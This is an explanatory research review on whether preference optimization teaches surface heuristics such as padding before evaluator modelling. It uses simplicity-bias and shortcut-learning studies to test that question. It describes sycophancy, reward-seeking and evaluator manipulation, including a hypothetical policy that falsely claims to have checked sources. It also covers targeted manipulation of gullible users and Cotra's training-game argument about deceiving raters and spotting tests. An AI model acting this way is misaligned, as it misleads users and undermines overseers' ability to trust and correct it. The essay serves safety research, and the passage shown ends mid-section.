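# Does preference optimization learn surface heuristics before it learns to model and manipulate evaluators?

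## What the question asks and how preference optimization works

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It can then continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers next train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then collect judgements of its own answers. A paid rater may pick the better of two answers, a user may click thumbs-up, another language model may score an answer, or a program may run the model's code and report whether the tests passed. Training on these judgements makes highly rated answers more likely.

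The evaluator is the person or system that judges the answers, and the policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing answers. A policy can raise its score with a surface heuristic, such as writing longer answers for everyone if raters tend to favour them. It can also model what a particular evaluator will accept and supply that, which in the worst case includes misleading the evaluator. The question is which of these a policy learns first, and what the order depends on. This is hard to settle because both kinds of policy can produce the same text and because "first" has several meanings.

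### From a judgement to a training signal

Around the time ChatGPT came out, the standard recipe had three steps. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists roughly 10,000 instruction examples for the first, 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers for the second, and another 100,000 prompts for the third. The comparisons can't be used directly in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, because a rater's choice is not a numerical score.

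The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

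Developers then fit a reward model to the recorded choices by making those choices as probable as possible under the formula above. The reward model is a second network, often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Its only inputs are the prompt and the answer, not the rater's reasons for choosing. If accurate answers also happen to be long, a preference for accuracy and a preference for length therefore fit the data equally well. The model uses one score function for all raters, but prompts can contain hints about who is asking, so it can learn to score praise higher after one kind of prompt and candour higher after another.

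In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the policy towards

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets its price. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for having it: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. They also give the exact solution:

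$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one, so the ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by reward. If the starting model would write two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$. An answer that has zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

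This matters for the question of order because anything the model learned in pretraining can be reweighted from the first step. But the formula describes an optimum, and real runs stop short of it. The formula does not determine which high-scoring behaviours a policy picks up along the way, or in what order.

Other methods change the route from judgement to update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the solution above so that the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. Writing $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, training minimizes

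$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In its basic form, DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or trial and error. Training therefore provides no feedback on how the evaluator would judge a new trick that the policy starts to produce.

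Thumbs-up data rate single answers instead of comparing pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, showed that a model can learn from labels of "desirable" or "undesirable" on single answers, which they note are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. When the labels come from users, the evaluator is also the person whose question the model is answering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, so the episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up training.

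Reinforcement learning with an automated grader replaces the learned score with a check. The grader may compare a result with a known answer, run test code, or use a language model to mark the response against a written rubric. Lambert describes runs that make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems, and notes that many developers drop the KL penalty, so the training objective no longer penalizes moving away from the starting model.

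### One essay, four policies

Suppose a student pastes in an essay, mentions spending a month on it, and asks for comments. The essay is weak because its thesis is muddled and two of its sources do not support the claims they are cited for. Four policies respond, and all get the same high score.

One policy returns nine hundred words with headings, bullet points and a warm opening line. It follows a surface heuristic, a rule about the form of an answer that it applies whoever is judging. If every response had to be plain prose of at most two hundred words, this policy would lose its advantage. Changing the user would reveal nothing, because the policy writes the same sort of answer for everyone.

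Tailoring means changing the answer according to cues about the user or rater. Here the cue is the month of work, and the tailoring policy responds with praise. A test for tailoring keeps the essay the same but changes the user, who now says that a rival wrote it and asks for harsh criticism. If the policy's description of the thesis changes from "ambitious" to "muddled", the policy was responding to the person. This doesn't show that it represents anything about that person, because a simple association between mentions of effort and words of praise would be enough to produce the praise.

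A third policy has and uses an evaluator model, an internal representation of what the evaluator will accept. A policy uses such a model if its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the evaluator change. For example, the policy might represent its grader as a language model with a rubric that rewards three specific criticisms, each with a suggested repair, and so write three criticisms with repairs. These may well be good criticisms, they fit into two hundred words, and they stay the same for another user as long as the grader is the same. But if the policy is trained on documents stating that the grader rewards only encouragement, while students themselves want criticism, it stops criticising. The documents specify what students want because a helpful policy might otherwise infer that students want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a measurement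 on this idea in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and they call the behaviour reward-seeking.

The last policy tells the student that it has checked the two doubtful sources and that both hold up, when it has checked neither. This is evaluator manipulation, which means winning approval by giving the evaluator false beliefs or by distorting its judgement. The student clicks thumbs-up because they cannot detect the false claim, though a user with the sources open could. Manipulation does not by itself imply an evaluator model, since training could have reinforced a phrase like "I checked the sources" because approval tended to follow it. Changing what the policy believes about the user helps to test for an evaluator model here too. If the policy stops making the false claim once it believes that the user has the sources, it is using some representation of what the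 user can see.

A policy that gave the student candid and useful comments could also earn the same score, and its assessment would stay the same under all three changes. But on the original prompt with the original grader, an observer may be unable to tell its output from that of a policy that models the evaluator.

The better-known term "reward hacking" is too broad to separate these cases. It means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure, which doesn't require a model of the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues mention the agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race, which it could do without representing a grader. Real language models also mix strategies. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, because a model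 might follow simple user-pleasing rules in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training.

### Being able to model people, and using it for reward

Preference optimization mostly does not have to build a policy's ability to model its evaluator from nothing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that predicting the next word already pushes a model to infer the beliefs, goals and intentions of whoever produced the text, since those shape what comes next.

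The evidence that pretraining produces this ability is patchier than the argument that it should. Psychologists test the ability in children with the false belief task. A character puts an object somewhere, another character moves it, and the child has to say where the first one will look. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, ran such stories through saved copies from the training of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The Pythia models, which had seen about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance at every size. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, late in pretraining. They passed the false-belief stories only when the wording mentioned what the character "thinks", and did worse than chance when the story said only that the character looks for the object.

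Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found something similar across 17 open models. Larger models did better when the character had a false belief and worse when the character had watched the object being moved and knew where it was. The word "thinks" seems to push a model towards answering that the character is wrong. People also use the word to suggest that a belief is mistaken, so this is a sensible association to learn from text, but it is not the same as tracking what somebody knows.

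More direct evidence that models represent their users has the same weakness. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input) on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Then *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) showed that a classifier using only the words and letter sequences in the user's messages, with no language model involved, scores 0.91 to 0.98. The published accuracies don't establish whether the model represents its user, because, as with the tailored essay comments, a cue and a model of the person predict the same output.

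Pretraining seems to give sufficiently large and well-trained models some usable ability to represent what people believe and want, though the ability appears brittle in the modest open models where researchers can watch it form. Acquiring the ability and learning to use it also overlap somewhat in time. Rivière and colleagues found that post-training, including DPO, improved the 13-billion-parameter model most on the hard false-belief stories, which don't contain the word "thinks".

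A policy that can model evaluators must still learn to use that ability to earn reward. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation view of post-training, in which training mostly amplifies behaviour that the pretrained model can already produce, and the reweighting formula fits that view well. If the view is right, a policy could start exploiting its model of an evaluator quickly, because it would need no new capabilities. But training must favour doing so, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a policy can earn high reward without representing reward at all. In reinforcement learning, a prompt gives no training signal when every sampled answer gets the same score, so many developers filter out problems that are too easy or too hard. If long, well-formatted answers already get full marks from every evaluator, a policy earns no further reward by working out who is marking.

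### Three meanings of "before"

The most literal reading of the question concerns the order of learning within one training run. Researchers study this by comparing early and late checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Højmark and colleagues did this with a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 and found that the later checkpoint was more responsive to beliefs about the grader. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions of their input before complex ones, also concerns order within a run.

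"Before" can also mean "with less feedback". To test this, one would train separate models on, say, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand judgements and compare them after training. Early and late checkpoints from a single run are not a reliable substitute, because a late checkpoint may have trained for a long time on little feedback. Once the reward model is in place, the policy can train against it for thousands of steps without a new human judgement, and runs with automated graders use the same problems repeatedly.

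To say that a model learns something early, we need a measure of training progress. Step counts depend on settings that vary from run to run, so researchers often use the KL distance from the starting model instead. But this distance also varies by method. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL distance than sampling several answers and keeping the best.

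Finally, the claim may be that surface heuristics appear in smaller models and evaluator modelling only in larger ones. This could be true even if the claim about order during training is false. A small model that cannot represent other people's beliefs will show only surface heuristics at every checkpoint. A large model might learn to model human raters during pretraining and use that ability from the first hundred steps of preference optimization. Surface heuristics would then come first as model size increases, but not during the large model's training run. Evidence for one reading therefore doesn't support the others without further argument.

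### Why the order matters

Surface heuristics have effects that are easy to measure. A developer can plot answer length over a training run, compare answers at equal length, or add a penalty for padding. These effects are about as visible in the finished model as they were during training.

A policy that has learned to model its evaluator is much harder for a developer to correct than one that relies on surface heuristics. Developers usually correct a policy that has learned the wrong thing by adding training cases in which the wrong thing and the right thing diverge. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against a reward-seeking policy, because if it predicts the grader correctly on the new cases, it scores well on those too. It may also score well on alignment evaluations, as long as it accurately predicts what they reward.

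Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show that standard tests can miss learned manipulation. They trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the models learned to manipulate susceptible users while treating the rest properly, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, these models often looked no worse than before training. The simulated users' backgrounds contained fairly plain hints of gullibility, so the models could have learned to target users by responding to those cues, without modeling the evaluator.

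If preference optimization reliably learns surface heuristics first, padding and flattery in an early checkpoint are a useful warning, and developers have time to fix the evaluator before the policy starts to exploit a model of it. If it doesn't, a developer who removes the padding and sees no other problems has only weak evidence that the policy isn't manipulating the evaluator.

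## Simplicity bias and shortcut learning in supervised networks

The best-controlled experiments on what neural networks learn first come from supervised learning, in which a network trains on correctly labeled inputs, such as photographs marked "car" or "truck". Fitting a reward model is also supervised learning, because each pair of answers is labeled with the rater's choice. Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each following the gradient in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

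A network has learned a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but that its designers did not want it to learn. Researchers can build a dataset in which a simple feature and a complex feature both predict the label, then test which one the network uses.

### Networks that ignore half of the picture

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many cuts it takes to separate the two classes. One cut is enough on a linear coordinate, where one class has high values and the other has low values. On a five-slab coordinate, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. One of the paper's datasets had one linear coordinate and forty-nine five-slab coordinates, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly.

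Shuffling a coordinate's values across examples tests whether a trained network uses that coordinate, because it breaks the link with the label and leaves everything else in place. The test for tailoring similarly changes the user and keeps the essay the same. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other forty-nine changed no predictions and barely changed the networks' confidence. The result was the same for a network trained on data with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one. The networks could have learned the slabs, since networks trained on the same amount of data without the linear coordinate used them to reach 100% accuracy.

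In the image version, each example in one class has a handwritten zero from MNIST stacked above a photograph of a car from CIFAR-10, and each example in the other class has a handwritten one above a truck. Four standard image-recognition networks all relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle images.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a small network and got the same result. Muon, a newer training algorithm that gives more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, did not help. A more forceful method, which did help, was to identify the strongest directions in the network's weights after each round of training, then restart with a new network that was blocked from using them. Over successive rounds the networks came to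 depend on the vehicles, and swapping car for truck eventually caused errors on more than 60% of images. On larger image networks, the method no longer produced more varied features than ordinary retraining.

Networks can also rely on a simple feature when a more complex one predicts the labels better. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while every slab coordinate still predicted all of them. The networks used the linear coordinate anyway and scored about 95% on new examples. They scored between 98% and 100% on their training examples, apparently because they had memorized many of those that the linear coordinate could not predict instead of learning the slabs.

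Part of the reason is that networks learn the linear coordinate quickly. Shah and colleagues proved that, on a simplified dataset, a network with one hidden layer can classify nearly everything using the linear coordinate after a few training steps, when the weights on the slab coordinate have barely moved from their random starting values. Their experiments, however, examined networks after training. They show that a network can use only the simple feature, which is a different and stronger claim than that it learns the simple feature first.

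### What makes a feature simple for a network

Simplicity in this sense is partly a property of the network. Each unit in a network applies a fixed activation function to its input, usually one that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on collages of a digit and a photograph that both predicted the class. Networks with the usual activation function did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then searched for an activation function that would do well on such images. Networks that used it, with the architecture otherwise unchanged, relied much more on the photographs.

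The new function did not remove the problem. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone, and with enough further training the networks gradually returned to relying on the digits. Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference reflects how well an architecture suits the data and is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent. The prediction that length is simple for a language model and evaluators are complex therefore depends on the model and could be wrong.

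Networks also favour simple features in their internal representations, even when they have to learn complex ones too. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. It had to give the value of one input, which was easy, and say whether the sum of four others was odd or even, which was hard. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, and eventually reported both perfectly. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the network's internal activity, and its share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one.

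Part of the gap came from the order of learning, and it narrowed when the researchers taught the hard fact first. It vanished when they also counted every way the network might represent those four inputs, instead of looking only for odd or even. There were also exceptions. ResNets, image networks whose connections can skip layers, represented shape most strongly in one experiment, although they learned colour first and shape last. One common optimizer, combined with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, gave the hard fact a slight advantage by the end. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the part that reads the input represented sentence structure more strongly than simpler properties of the words.

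In the network with two facts, a plot of the two strongest patterns of internal activity showed only the easy fact, although the network computed both without error. A similar plot for a policy might show length and layout but miss a representation of the grader that the policy also used.

### Order within a training run

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest demonstration of a simple rule giving way to a more complex one during training. The researchers asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. A rule about one body part, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs. The researchers also trained a small network on each participant's exact sequence of 240 trials.

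When the bugs came in random order, people's accuracy on the two exceptions fell to 44% in the first block of trials. That is worse than guessing, as expected if people apply the rule to everything. By the third block, about 48% followed the rule alone and 25% followed the rule with its exceptions. People who were following the rule in one block were also much more likely to master the exceptions in the next (30%) than people who were doing anything else (12%). Many people therefore seem to have learned the rule before the exceptions, but 30% of the people and 40% of the networks were still using the rule alone in the final test.

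The researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise level to reproduce human accuracy, so the match between people and networks is less impressive than it looks. Still, the networks show both outcomes, replacement and getting stuck, under one set of conditions.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) provides some theory for the early phase. It proves that when two-layer networks start with very small weights, a few directions in the data dominate early learning, however many units the network has. A large network therefore behaves like a small one at first.

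Tsoy and Konstantinov's later result shows that training does not always move steadily from simple features to complex ones. For one family of datasets in which no straight boundary separates the classes, the bias towards simple features grew stronger late in training, as the network's remaining error approached zero. They suggest that features from the middle of training may be more useful for new tasks, and their experiments with paired digits and photographs supported this. The drift back to digits in Teney and colleagues' collages also suggests that the bias can strengthen late in training. Training for more steps on the same data can therefore push a network back towards a shortcut, although on the account that follows, more data should push it away from one.

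### Paying for a rule and for its errors

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference for simple rules as a matter of description length. Suppose that one person has a list of raters' choices and wants to send it to another, who has the answers but not the choices. The sender can transmit a rule for predicting the choices and then whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct its mistakes. If rule $p$ takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, the expected length of the message for $N$ choices is

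$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the input and $y$ the label. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows with every example. With little data the cheapest message uses a crude rule. With more data a costlier rule pays for itself if it makes fewer errors.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would work for preference data. Suppose that a length rule, "raters prefer the longer answer", costs 10 bits and predicts 60% of comparisons. A rule that is right 60% of the time leaves

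$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.971$$

bits of uncertainty about each choice, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. An evaluator model costs 5,000 bits and predicts 75% of comparisons, leaving 0.811 bits each. It saves 0.160 bits per comparison over the length rule and costs 4,990 bits more, so it wins after about 31,000 comparisons. If pretraining has already supplied most of what the evaluator model needs and its cost falls to 200 bits, it wins after about 1,200.

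| Comparisons | Length rule (10 bits) | Evaluator model, learned from nothing (5,000 bits) | Evaluator model after pretraining (200 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 107 | 5,081 | 281 |
| 1,000 | 981 | 5,811 | 1,011 |
| 10,000 | 9,720 | 13,113 | 8,313 |
| 100,000 | 97,105 | 86,128 | 81,328 |

*Total description length in bits, from the invented figures above.*

With the same numbers, the account doesn't always put the simple rule first. The length rule saves only 0.029 bits per comparison over having no rule, so it takes about 340 comparisons to offset the 10 bits needed to encode it. An evaluator model that took less than about 65 bits to encode would overtake it before then, and the length rule would not be the best choice at any amount of data. The order depends on how many bits each rule saves per comparison relative to the bits needed to encode it.

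Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was above or below five, and could use the digit's shape or its colour. Colour was easier to learn but predicted the label less reliably. They trained separate networks on different amounts of data, and those with few examples relied on colour while those with many relied on shape. When colour was made less reliable, the switch to shape took fewer examples, as the formula implies.

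In a second set of experiments, each image also carried a small watermark indicating which of several sources it came from, and therefore how colour and label were related. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape, but with more data they learned the watermarks and relied on shape less. This switch came later when there were more watermark patterns to memorize. The setup is about as close as these experiments come to preference optimization, where a prompt can also contain signs of who is judging. But it resembles tailoring more than evaluator modelling, because a network can succeed by memorizing how to respond to each watermark. The results also show that extra data can teach a network a rule that depends on the source, when less data would have left it with one that works everywhere.

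Across all their variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were gradual, and networks near the crossover used both features. One reason not to read too much into the correlation is the way in which the researchers measured the cost of a rule. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up how much worse the predictions were along the way than at the end:

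$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p_N(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_i(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's prediction before it has seen example $i$, and $p_N$ is the prediction of the finished network. On this measure, a rule is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so explaining fast learning by simplicity would be circular. Only the prediction about competition could have failed, namely the amount of data at which a network with both features available switches from one to the other.

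This measure explains why pretraining matters so much in the invented example. A network that starts with good predictions accumulates little excess error. Marty and colleagues mention this as an implication, but all the networks in their experiments started from random weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) develops a closely related measure for fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. The measure adds up the model's error on each training example before the model learns from that example, then subtracts the error the fine-tuned model would make on the same number of new examples.

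Donoway and colleagues designed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, because comparing accuracy before and after can fail to tell them apart. In one of their toy models, learning the expected answer format produces an early burst of improvement unrelated to gaining the ability being taught. A model would therefore learn form first even if it already had everything else it needed. In another toy model, a pattern that matters only on rare inputs adds little to average performance, so a rule for handling a few unusual raters should be worth learning only with a lot of data. Nobody has used either measure to find out how much information a pretrained language model needs to learn a model of its evaluators, and the 200 bits above are a guess.

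More data will not always lead a network to learn the complex rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on inputs that contained random errors and tested whether they learned the function that correctly labels clean inputs. The transformers succeeded for some orderly functions and usually failed for randomly chosen ones. With noisy inputs, the best available predictor is often simpler than the true function, and transformers are also biased toward simpler functions. Clues about a rater are similarly noisy. A student who mentions a month of work may want praise or may want to know what went wrong. If the clue is unreliable enough, treating everyone alike could be the best policy no matter how much data there is.

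### Whether an early shortcut blocks later learning

A network that has learned a shortcut might have no reason to learn anything else. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out how this happens with the most common loss function for classification. Let $m$ be the network's score in favour of the correct label. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

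$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

At $m = 0$, where the network gives both labels equal probability, this factor is 0.5. At $m = 5$ it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The factor applies to every feature in the example, so once a fast-learned feature has made the network confident, the slower ones receive almost no training signal, even though they also predict the label.

They proved a version of this for very wide networks, whose output is approximately a linear function of their weights. The proof assumes two classes and two features that overlap in the examples. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger feature and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2) < 0$, so strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. In a small demonstration with points on a plane, the network stopped using the vertical coordinate when they moved the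 two classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network used that coordinate again when they added a penalty on large output scores, which keeps it from becoming so confident.

The loss function for a reward model is the same, with $m$ as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. But starvation requires a shortcut that is nearly always right. The invented length rule is right 60% of the time, and the score gap that fits this best is about 0.4. The factor is then 0.4 for comparisons that the rule predicts correctly and 0.6 for the others. Its average is 0.48, down from 0.5 before training, so nearly all of the signal is still available to other features. A shortcut that predicts human choices this poorly can be learned first without preventing the model from learning other features, whereas one that predicts an automated grader almost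 perfectly might prevent a good deal of that learning.

When the training data includes counterexamples, a shortcut that a model has fully exploited can even help it learn the real rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut was right in training, then tested the models on sequences where it was always wrong. None of the 30 two-layer models with two attention heads learned to add up the numbers when the shortcut was right half the time, and so carried no information, but 23 of 30 did when it was right 90% of the time.

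Gradient starvation of the shortcut itself probably explains the change of strategy. Once a model answers 90% of the examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the other 10% dominate it. In these two-layer models, the counterexamples produced about 17 times as much gradient as the rest by the end of training. Chou and Hoang observed that this imbalance and the change of strategy occur together, but they did not intervene to show that one causes the other.

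Model size also mattered. None of the 30 one-layer, single-head models escaped the shortcut, even though counterexamples came to dominate the gradient in these models too, by a factor of about nine. A run counted as successful if it got every test example right at any checkpoint, but under a stronger penalty on large weights, 15 of 21 successful runs later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

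The timing of counterexamples seems to matter. In Rubruck and colleagues' bug task, showing the ordinary bugs first and gradually adding exceptions raised the share of people who learned both from 44% to 65%. Starting with many exceptions and phasing them out lowered it to 19%. The networks showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Rubruck and colleagues argue that early training compresses away information the simple rule doesn't use, making it hard to recover later, and that a run of exceptions pushes learners to recover it.

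Many networks may keep a shortcut when they learn the intended feature, rather than replace it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports experiments in which networks formed separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended feature, and kept the shortcut even after they had fully learned the intended feature. Simpler or more reliable shortcuts slowed the learning of the intended feature, and the two phases of learning sometimes overlapped. If policies behave like this, one that has learned to model its evaluator may still pad its answers, and padding in a finished model would be weak evidence about whether it has learned anything more sophisticated.

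### How far the analogy carries

Almost all of these networks started from random weights, which already make some features easier to learn than others. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the easy feature from their network's internal activity with at least 98% accuracy before any training. A language model starts preference optimization with different features already easy to learn. Its training data includes a great deal about what people like to hear, and although the evidence that it can track an individual's beliefs is patchy, telling an anxious student from an impatient expert may be no harder for it than counting words. Experiments on untrained networks cannot settle which of these is easier for a pretrained model. A later section covers the direct evidence on pretraining and model size.

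The analogy is closest for the reward model, which learns from fixed examples with a standard classification loss. If raters' preferences contain an easy pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, these experiments give good reason to expect a reward model to learn it, and possibly to rely on it more than the raters did. The policy is not directly rewarded for learning anything about the raters that the reward model missed. Its evaluator is the reward model, which it may be able to exploit with little understanding of people.

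The comparison with a classifier fits the policy itself less well. Every image in the stacked dataset showed the network both the digit and the vehicle, but in reinforcement learning the policy is rewarded only for answers it samples. A subtle way of pleasing a particular evaluator is therefore not reinforced until it appears in a sample, while a simple habit such as adding another paragraph appears constantly. This gives surface heuristics an advantage unrelated to how complex they are to represent.

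Training a policy on its own outputs can also weaken the reinforcement of a heuristic. Once a policy answers every prompt at length, its attempts at a given prompt no longer differ much in length, so length can no longer explain why one scored higher than another. Other differences between the answers then account for more of the training signal. This resembles the saturation in Chou and Hoang's transformers, and the policy could go on to model the evaluator or simply give better answers. This shift would not happen as long as the reward model kept rewarding every extra paragraph and the policy kept adding more.

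The complex features in shortcut research, such as the vehicle, the digit's shape and the sum of the numbers, are also what a designer would want a network to learn, so moving past the shortcut is an improvement. In preference optimization, at least two complex rules could replace the length rule, one that tracks whether an answer is good and one that tracks whether the evaluator will accept it. The two rules agree wherever the evaluator judges well. Where the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, the second rule predicts the training signal better, and a description-length account favours it once there is enough data for its better predictions to save more bits than any extra complexity adds.

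## Theoretical arguments: task-specific heuristics against reasoning about the grader

Experiments on small classifiers show that networks often learn simple rules rather than complex ones. These experiments can't establish whether training on judgements favours a policy that models its evaluator, and the debate about that has been mostly theoretical. Some arguments start from the reward a policy could gain by modelling its evaluator, others from the way training changes a network. A toy model published in 2026 can express both in the same few equations.

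### Cotra's training game

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, imagines a company that trains one large model by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, such as programming, games and business advice, with human judgement behind many of the rewards. She first assumes that this works and that the model becomes a creative planner able to automate scientific research. She infers that such a model will know that it is a machine learning model, that people rate its work, and what those people tend to overlook, which she calls situational awareness. She thinks developers could hardly prevent this, because automating research includes automating research on models like this one, and because human feedback carries a lot of information about the people who give it.

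Her next premise is that raters make systematic mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, and the model had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have gotten more reward by not saying so. Raters today also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many people. A policy can get extra reward by going along with any such mistake.

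The last premise is that training pushes the policy towards whatever strategy gets the most reward across all its tasks. If so, the best strategy is to work out what raters will reward and do it, which means behaving well in most cases and deceiving people in the rest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

A few exploitable cases are enough for the argument. Where raters judge correctly, an honest policy and a game-playing one earn the same reward, so the game-playing policy comes out ahead if there is even one kind of case in which deception earns more. An honest policy can at best match it, and only if the training data contain no such case that the model could recognize. The usual remedies don't change this comparison. The game-playing policy can still gain by manipulating more thoughtful raters, or by guessing which cases are tests designed to catch deception.

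Cotra compares finished strategies, so her argument allows for a long early phase of padding and flattery before the model understands its situation. Her last premise is the most doubtful, since gradient training does not survey all possible strategies and pick the best. Some people have suggested to her that training might favour honest strategies even when they earn slightly less. She replies that it would be dangerous to bet on deep learning being powerful enough to automate science but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more. That is a good reason for caution but only weak evidence that training will find the strategy. A policy can also exploit many of the raters' mistakes without modelling the raters. For example, if raters trust a confident tone, a policy can earn reward through a habit of sounding confident.

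### Reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related problem using a simple example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor needs information about this to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

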